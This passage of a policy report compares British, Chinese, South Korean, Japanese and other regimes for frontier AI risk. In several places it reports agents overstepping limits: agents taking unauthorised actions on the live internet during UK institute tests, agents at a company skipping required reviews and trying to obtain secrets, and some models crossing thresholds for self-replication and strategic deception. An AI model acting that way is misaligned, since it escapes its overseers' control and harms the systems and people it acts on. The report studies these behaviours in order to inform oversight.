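Because the replication tasks are simplified, a model that passes them has shown parts of the ability but might still fail against real security. The tasks also measure whether a model could escape and provide little evidence about whether it would try.

The AI Security Institute's alignment programme deals more with that second question. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, which sets out the programme's research agenda, calls for tests that would still work on a model actively trying to deceive its testers, and for ways to assess work that people lack the expertise, time or money to check properly. The institute has been distributing more than £15 million in research grants, so some of this work takes place outside government.

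### Two evaluations

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that later became subject to American export restrictions, on a simulated 32-step attack against a computer network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

A long chain of steps is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles, because one mistake can end the attempt. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of them to complete 30% of its attempts. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate would be useful to an attacker who could keep trying, although failed attempts might alert the target. The simulation also can't show how the model would do against a particular company with its own defences and security staff.

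In the second evaluation, the institute ran its agents 122 times. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These are the nineteen unauthorised actions of July 2026 that Schwab and colleagues mention.

The 8% figure is evidence about control, since the testers had set limits and the agents went beyond them. It is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, which would depend on their tasks and how much access they had. The incidents also do not prove that the agents had developed aims of their own, because an agent can exceed its permissions just to finish the task a person gave it.

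These incidents took place in the institute's own tests, so a reporting duty that applied only to developers might not have required anyone to disclose them. Even a government that wants to make AI safer can create some risk by testing it.

### What happens after a finding

The institute has no statutory mandate, and it can't demand a model for testing, delay a release or impose a fine. If it discovered that an unreleased model gives expert help with a nerve agent, it could tell the developer, suggest better safeguards and test the model again. But the developer could still release the model if it decided the remaining risk was acceptable.

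*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out where this arrangement could fail. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last failure is probably the most serious, because the institute would know about the danger and still be unable to prevent it.

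Its findings do influence ministers. On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), they also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

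IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that part of the evidence was the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months.

Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day and called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but none of these steps changed developers' legal obligations.

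### What British law requires

Schwab and colleagues found twelve relevant provisions in binding British law, all in two sector-specific statutes. None of these provisions places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Britain is typical in this respect, since only the EU, among the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, legally requires developers to evaluate models.

Older laws apply to people who misuse AI. Someone who made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would break the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and someone who directed an agent to break into a hospital's computers could face prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Neither act requires developers to test their models.

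The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the most relevant pending law, would tighten rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill's main duties would fall on the likely targets of cyberattacks, and it would not place comparable duties on a developer whose model helped an attacker.

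Even some likely targets would be outside the bill's new rules. In November a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The government has so far promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services.

Members of both Houses tried to make the bill address AI more directly. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel proposed an amendment for emergencies in which an AI system contributed to a compromise of computer networks, whether or not it acted autonomously. UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron used an amendment in the House of Lords to ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and large language models.

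The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The new clause, quoted in Miller's *Cyber security*, would let the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This would put loss of control, at least as a cause of cyber incidents, into a British statute.

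The clause's reach is unclear. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller, who thinks the clause is too weak, presents it mainly as a way to collect information after something has gone wrong. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Later regulations will presumably determine which reading is more accurate, but Parliament is being asked to approve the power before seeing them.

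Miller gives an example of what the clause could miss. Agents at his company changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval. One tried to obtain secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences blocked it. Since no incident followed, the company could choose whether to report the attempt. The government announced on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Such reports would be particularly useful for loss of control, where regulators have few past disasters to learn from.

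By early December the cyber bill had not become law, and the government had not introduced a separate bill on frontier AI. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers were exploring powers that month to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In its statement after Burnham's November evidence, Downing Street promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill or the access restrictions.

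### Voluntary access or legal powers

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session, a more specific law than the Joint Committee had proposed. The Business Committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds and of any power to stop an unsafe model. In California, SB 53 already addresses some of the other gaps, at least partly, through incident reporting, whistleblower protection and disclosure of risks from internal use.

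The committee wants a new regulator separate from the institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and prohibit a release. These powers would apply during development, so they could address a misalignment cycle inside a company, which is difficult under the EU's rules.

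One argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies may be more willing to share an unfinished model, and to admit its weaknesses, when the people testing it can't punish them. The institute can also design a new test as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for Parliament or a regulator to amend a rule. Britain also has limited leverage to require access, because companies based in the United States and China build most of the best models.

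Smith adds that more regulation could leave Britain waiting for the models it needs for its own cyber defences. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, using the United States as the comparison, and 11% in the EU. Such delays are a real drawback, since defenders need good models to find software flaws before attackers do. But Britain had no frontier AI law when developers delayed or withheld these releases, so such a law can't have caused the 7%. The difference between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points, and privacy or competition rules could account for some of it.

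The case for powers is that developers might stop cooperating. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that the companies used different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance. A company under commercial pressure could withdraw from testing just when its model had become dangerous, or let the institute test the model and then ignore the results.

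A separate regulator would preserve some of the present arrangement's benefits, because the institute would remain a technical adviser. But companies would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator, and some might become less candid.

The case for a legal right to test models before release, together with compulsory incident reporting, seems stronger than the case for relying on voluntary cooperation. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and the institute could test models from those that don't. Britain could enforce these requirements by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. A power to stop a release is harder to justify. A British ban would not stop attackers abroad from using the model against British targets, and it might deny British defenders the same tool. A ban in one country would achieve even less if the developer planned to publish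 the model's weights.

### Coverage levels

| Risk | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 | AI Security Institute's tests of models and safeguards |
| Cyber offence | 2 | AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations |
| Loss of control | 2 | AI Security Institute's autonomy tests and work on alignment and control |
| Weight security | 1 | Voluntary guidance from 2023 |
| Power concentration | 0 | Not named |

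The cyber bill could raise the scores for cyber offence and loss of control to 3, but only if the final text or later regulations impose duties on developers. A power to collect information from a hospital whose AI agent had gone wrong would not be enough.

Weight security scores 1 because the government listed securing model weights as a good practice for frontier developers in guidance it published before its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's self-replication tests are relevant to a model that copies its own weights, but they don't examine whether a developer could stop someone from stealing them.

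The score for power concentration is the most open to dispute. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a description of frontier AI as "also a question of democratic power", but that phrase does not identify the risk of a small group using AI to seize or keep power. The competition authority monitors the market for AI models, which is a different problem.

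## China

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off its domestic market, which neither California nor Britain can do. It uses this power mainly to control the content AI systems give the public. China covers biological weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control mostly in guidance, although a draft export rule of October 2026 would address some of these risks in law.

### Binding rules

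Four sets of national rules matter most for companies that offer AI services.

| Rules | In force since | Main harms |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Banned political content, discrimination, misuse of personal data, overuse by minors |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Deception by AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Network attacks, data leaks, illegal content |
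| Measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence and manipulation, especially of minors |

The generative-AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and stop their models from producing material that incites subversion of the state. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document that turned these duties into a test. It listed 31 risks in five groups: political and other illegal content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions. If its staff checked the model's answers by hand, they had to sample at least 1,000 questions and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at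 least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

The same document told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but none of these dangers was among the 31 risks. An examiner might treat a recipe for a nerve agent as illegal content, but the list did not require companies to look for one. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

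The other three sets of rules have less to do with catastrophic risk. The labelling measures require AI-generated content to carry a visible notice, hidden metadata or both. The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as companions. A draft from December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. The amended Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI that mentions risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the article describes what the state will do and does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

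As in other countries, older criminal and biosecurity laws also apply to misuse.

### Registration before release

A public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and registration before launch. The company sends its test results, data sources and lists of blocked keywords to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there test the model themselves by asking it questions and pass the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The CAC has registered hundreds of services this way.

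In principle, this registration requirement gives the state a powerful way to limit catastrophic risk. Officials could refuse to register a new chatbot if they found that it gave expert help with a pathogen. The CAC already has the staff and procedures to examine models, built up over decades of controlling online content.

But the examination consists mainly of questions and answers, so it would reveal little about an agent that evades its developer's controls during a long task. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could therefore run a misalignment cycle on internal models, or offer a model only to foreign customers, without registering. Registration gives the state control over public release, and the state has so far designed it around content. Extending it to biological misuse would require little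 more than new test questions and examiners who understand the answers, while covering loss of control would require different tests and a wider scope.

### What the safety framework names

China's main official text on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) explains that TC260 published the first version in September 2024 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. That version already mentioned AI assistance with weapons, automated cyberattacks, and the possibility that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control.

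Version 2.0, published in September 2025, goes further. It describes how extremists could extract the basic science of CBRN weapons that models learn from their training data. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts CBRN misuse among the main areas where risk coverage has developed, and links the revision to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. The framework also covers the use of AI to find security flaws and automate cyberattacks. It grades risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it.

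The clearest change is that the new version includes loss of control in its governing principles. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". The commentary is his interpretation, but the regulator chose to publish it.

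The framework is an official document. The CAC guided its development, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that research organisations and leading companies also took part. The technical recommendations cover each stage of an AI system's life, but no company has to follow them.

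### Other bodies and documents

Several other Chinese texts and organisations address catastrophic risk, and foreign readers can easily mistake a research group's proposal for government policy.

| Text or organisation | Who is behind it | Official? |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Communist Party leadership and State Council (the cabinet) | Yes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Universities, laboratories and state research institutes | A network with government support, not a regulator |
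| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No; the laboratory is state-backed and Concordia AI is an independent organisation |

The emergency plan lists AI safety with dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics. It directs officials to prepare but places no duties on developers. The association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI institutes. So far it has mostly been a forum for research and diplomacy, and it cannot require developers to submit models for testing.

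The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety frameworks of American developers. It defines "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. In July 2025 the laboratory and its partners tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, although some reasoning models crossed it.

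The results are well over a year old, so they are poor evidence about current models, but they show that Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, tests for misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. The laboratory also develops its own models, which makes it less independent than Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Controls on exporting models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export-control catalogue. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

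Until the new catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires exporters to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad. This covers sales of ownership, licences to foreign users and takeovers by foreign owners. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such a register in earlier revisions and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

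The draft would control a model's weights, source code and training techniques if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No Chinese model would have met the first test when the ministries published the draft. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models met the second test. The third test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on a single narrow measure.

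Other entries in the draft deal more directly with misuse. They would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences to export AI that helps find software flaws, a capability defenders also need. The commerce ministry warned that "non-state actors" could use such tools against critical infrastructure and government systems. It also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI technology in answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

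Safety is only part of the purpose of these rules. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. It also connects the rule on foreign takeovers with Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities then had the deal reversed. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), noted that the wider list targets industries in which China has a growing lead. The list also includes solar panels, which raise no concern about loss of human control.

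The exemptions also suggest that preventing misuse is a limited aim. The ministry said letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or programming interface would not count as exporting the technology. A hacker abroad could therefore use the model while its weights stayed in China. The US Commerce Department took the opposite approach in June, when it tried to restrict foreigners' remote access to Anthropic's models. China's draft also excludes technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source releases. An open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore go abroad with very little delay.

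The rules would also do little to prevent theft of model weights, since the announcement does not specify how companies should secure their servers. Their main effect on weights would be to stop companies from selling or licensing them to buyers the government distrusts.

### The dialogue with the United States

In September 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round that month, and the two governments scheduled the next for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

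If an escaped AI agent entered an American power company's network from a Chinese server, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message through the channel could help, provided that Beijing knew about the agent and Washington believed the explanation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal rule. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule might not cover a model that deceived its developer without disrupting a network.

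The agenda for US-China AI talks addresses catastrophic risk much more directly than China's binding rules do. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. He also expected an exchange on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

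Talks between Trump and Xi have produced limited results so far. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no content or timetable (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Xinhua's account, Xi said more generally that AI should remain "under human control" (as carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

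In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS gave a reason to expect slow progress between China and the United States: trust is very low, and neither side wants to limit itself if it doubts that the other will do the same. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither country yet has a national law that sets such requirements for catastrophic risk.

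### Early regulation or statements without duties

The Chinese frameworks can be read as drafts of future law. Chinese regulators often try out an idea in guidance before making it binding. TC260 published a voluntary guide to labelling AI content in August 2023, and binding labelling rules followed in 2025. The CAC guided the safety framework and also runs registration, so it could test for the framework's risks without a new statute. The commerce ministry raised concerns about "human control" in October 2026, which suggests that the framework's ideas are also reaching other parts of government.

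The framework can also be read the opposite way, as naming these risks without committing the government to act on them. When the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law a month after the release of Framework 2.0, it created no duty to assess catastrophic risk. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The framework is also partly for foreign readers. It supports a diplomatic initiative, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that it was issued in both Chinese and English. The Carnegie Endowment says the party's focus on "information content risks" has not wavered.

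The first reading is more convincing for cyber offence, where the export draft would create real prohibitions. The second fits loss of control better, since Chinese developers still have no duty to test for it after three years of official warnings. A revised registration standard that required tests for deception or self-replication would be much stronger evidence of a change than a third version of the framework.

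China also fits only half of the common claim about national regimes. Its binding rules concentrate on present harms, but its guidance names both misuse and loss of control, and neither risk had led to much law before the export draft. The main divide is therefore between present harms and catastrophes rather than between misuse and misalignment.

### Coverage levels

| Risk | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
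| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests; named in Framework 2.0 |
| Cyber offence | 2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests; named in Framework 2.0 |
| Loss of control | 2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests; named in Framework 2.0 |
| Weight security | 1 | Theft of model parameters named in the safety framework |
| Power concentration | 0 | Not named |

The three scores of 2 depend on treating Shanghai AI Laboratory as a public body. A stricter coder who treated it as a state-funded developer would give each of these risks a 1.

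Cyber offence comes closest to scoring a 3, because companies must already register before they export AI that generates malicious code. However, they only have to report the transfer, not assess or reduce the danger. The proposed ban would raise the score if it took effect, although it would not restrict the same tool inside China.

China scores 0 on power concentration because its rules on political content protect the Communist Party's hold on power and do not limit how the party uses AI to keep that power.

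## South Korea, Japan and other states without frontier developers

Most countries have to govern advanced models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, according to outside estimates, no company based there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only one of their twenty jurisdictions to have written its own binding duties for companies that build general-purpose models.

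### South Korea's general duty

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires certain developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission by a software industry group, sets out the three conditions under which these duties apply:

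- training the model took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

A model must meet all three criteria. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high and creates a presumption that the developer can rebut. The developer of a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under Article 32.

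Korean officials called their safety duties for frontier AI a world first, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Korea was the first country to impose such duties, but the EU's had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. No Korean company had reached the compute threshold by July 2026, on the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, so Article 32 could apply only to foreign developers. Those without an office in the country must appoint a local agent, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

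Schwab and colleagues found that the Act names no catastrophic risk. They identified general risks in it, along with harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The Act can still bind developers because it defines their duty by the harm a model might do. Developers must look for serious threats to life, safety and rights, whether these come from a criminal user or the model's own behaviour.

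A developer and the ministry may disagree about which risks the developer should have assessed. Suppose a company submits a careful assessment of discrimination, privacy and medical errors, but has never tested whether its model can help make a nerve agent or resist a shutdown. The ministry could argue that a nerve agent plainly threatens human life. The company could reply that the Act didn't require that test, and the ministry would have no equivalent of the EU's Recital 110 to settle the dispute. A general duty covers dangers that legislators didn't foresee, but it relies on the regulator to recognise them.

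According to DLA Piper, the minister can inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct their conduct. Fines go up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine, including defying a ministerial order. Neglecting a risk assessment isn't one of them, so a developer that did so would apparently be fined only if it then ignored an order. The maximum fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, but a suspension order that kept the model out of the Korean market would cost it far more.

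The Korea AI Safety Institute, a public body that the minister may operate under Article 12 of the Act, could provide some of the missing detail. Slides from Korea AISI (2025) show that its legal tasks include defining AI risks and supporting work under Article 32, and list loss of control, cyber intrusion and CBRN weapons among the risks of general-purpose AI. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* describes plans to define and evaluate risks that need national attention, such as models that help with chemical or biological weapons and models that get around human oversight. The institute has no enforcement powers, but the ministry could use the institute's list of risks when judging a company's assessment.

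### The implementing notices

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that a decree, ministerial notices and guidelines rank below the Act, in descending order of authority. The guidelines recommend good practice in monitoring, adversarial testing and incident handling. Notices can be binding, and the ministry has drafted one on how developers must carry out Article 32. It was still a draft when BSA commented on it in August 2026.

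The draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. Like the Act, it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It adds strict deadlines for reporting incidents. A company would have 24 hours after learning of an incident to notify the ministry, seven more days to report its first response, and 15 days from the first report to explain the cause and how it would prevent a repeat. California normally allows 15 days for the first report.

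The draft's definition of an incident may fit loss of control better than misuse. Harm must result from "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital network would probably qualify. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the developer could argue that the model had not malfunctioned, because it had worked as its user intended. The draft would also exclude many near misses, because it requires the risk to have materialised or public safety to have suffered serious harm.

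BSA wants the ministry to wait until a working group has finished reviewing the Act. The group began work in March 2026 and will probably consider whether a compute threshold still makes sense. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but some of its objections are reasonable. It warns that if companies must report every risk that materialises, they may list fewer risks. It proposes limiting reports to specified severe harms, such as deaths and major property damage. That would make the duty clearer, but it would exclude cases where a model deceived its developer without yet hurting anyone.

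BSA also points out an oddity in how the draft treats companies that modify a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5×10²⁵ operations, and a second fine-tunes it with another 6×10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁶, so if the other conditions were met, the second company could take on every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training. The first company would have no duties under the article, even though it knows much more about that training.

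Separate South Korean guidelines from 2026 ask banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident threatens, or might threaten, the financial system. They are broader than the draft notice because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a concern about a possible incident is enough to call for a report. But the guidelines are voluntary and apply to financial companies that use AI, so a developer whose model went wrong would not have to report anything under them.

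### Which risks the provisions name

Schwab and colleagues counted how often the risk assessment provisions in their sample, which includes the EU, named each kind of risk. A provision can name several kinds.

| Risk | Risk-assessment provisions |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Manipulation and harm to democracy | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| CBRN uplift | 11 |
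| Concentration of power | 5 |

The study had a special search rule for two risks, loss of control and CBRN uplift, and its counts for them are equal. These counts do not support the claim that regimes address misuse but seldom misalignment. The more noticeable gap is between these two risks and familiar concerns such as fundamental rights.

Five of the eleven CBRN provisions and five of the eleven on loss of control are EU rules that apply before release. The other nineteen jurisdictions therefore account for at most six of each.

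The study's 127 prohibitions, all from civilian rules, address catastrophic risk even less. Only one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability. Most of the prohibitions in the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights, where older laws already forbade similar conduct.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. A regulator could test whether a model can design a toxin before it is released, but could catch someone using the model to poison people only after they had started. However, only about a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities are legally binding, compared with half of those on uses. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

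### Where the catastrophic provisions are

More of the prohibitions concern loss of control than CBRN uplift, contrary to the common claim. However, nearly three-quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, and only a handful would remain without them. The Emirati prohibitions are mostly ethical principles that a stricter coder might not count. The only binding provisions the researchers found in the Emirates are two conditional limits on commercial deployment, in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial zone.

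The most practical rules on loss of control are in Australia and India. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in the sample that call for controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in New South Wales's assessment framework and one is in India's AI Governance Guidelines. The New South Wales framework binds only state agencies, and Australia's national online safety rules bind suppliers of internet services, so neither binds the companies that train models.

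India's guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for those who report. This may produce more candid reports than a system of fines, although a company with something to hide could stay silent. India is already stricter about cyberattacks. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations should report to it within six hours.

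Provisions on CBRN weapons are rarer. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, has the only such provision outside the EU that applies before a model's release. Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework of 2026 does not bind developers, but it gives government departments a standing mandate to classify AI risks in fifteen areas, including CBRN uplift.

The most useful test for CBRN risk is a human uplift test, which compares what people can do with a model and without it. Schwab and colleagues found that only two documents in their sample call for one, the EU's code of practice and a description of methods by Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the Asian, African or Latin American documents calls for one.

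### Guidance that companies obey

The researchers found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, all of them in non-binding guidance or strategy papers. If they had counted only binding law, Japan would look much like South Africa, where they found no qualifying document. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to keep certain suppliers out on national-security grounds, so it issued guidance that did not name them, and companies understood which suppliers it meant.

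Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for government also relies partly on commercial pressure. Suppliers must satisfy official check sheets on testing, and officials verify a system before release and after any major update to its model. A company could ignore these requirements without breaking a law, but it would probably lose the contract. Japan also adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), and an expert's account suggests that domestic companies may follow it closely.

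This pattern also appears outside Japan. An expert on the Emirates told the researchers that banks risk losing their licences if they disregard the central bank's AI guidance. In Chile, commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although the industry resisted at first.

These examples come from a few interviews, so they are evidence that legal form can mislead, but weak evidence of how often it does. They also involve companies that depend on the authority for licences, contracts or goodwill. A developer in California that sells little to Japanese ministries has less reason to treat their advice as an order. Obedience also makes guidance more effective only for the risks the guidance covers. If a check sheet covers only accuracy and personal data, even the most compliant supplier won't necessarily test whether its model gives help with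 pathogens.

### Deployment or release

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks states without frontier developers should concentrate on how people and organisations deploy AI. These states can't license or tax the companies that train the best models, and the US government resists foreign limits on those companies. The states do have power over banks, hospitals, online platforms and their own agencies. A financial supervisor can write next week to the banks it licenses, while a general AI law may take years, as in Brazil, where a bill has been before the legislature for more than three.

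Most of the jurisdictions in the study have in effect taken this approach. Fewer than one in three of their risk-assessment provisions apply to a model before release. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted laws that would impose duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

The main objection is that some harms depend on choices developers make before anyone deploys a model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A model's training data and safety training determine whether it can produce them, and if it can, people can make them in any country where the model is available. Models that could help with biological weapons pose a similar problem. A rule for Singapore's hospitals can't remove information about pathogens from a model, and an attacker doesn't need to go through a hospital to use it.

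Rules written for other fields also apply too late or not at all. A bank may have to report an AI incident that causes a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction. If its AI agent copied itself to an outside server without causing any of these, the bank might not have to report it.

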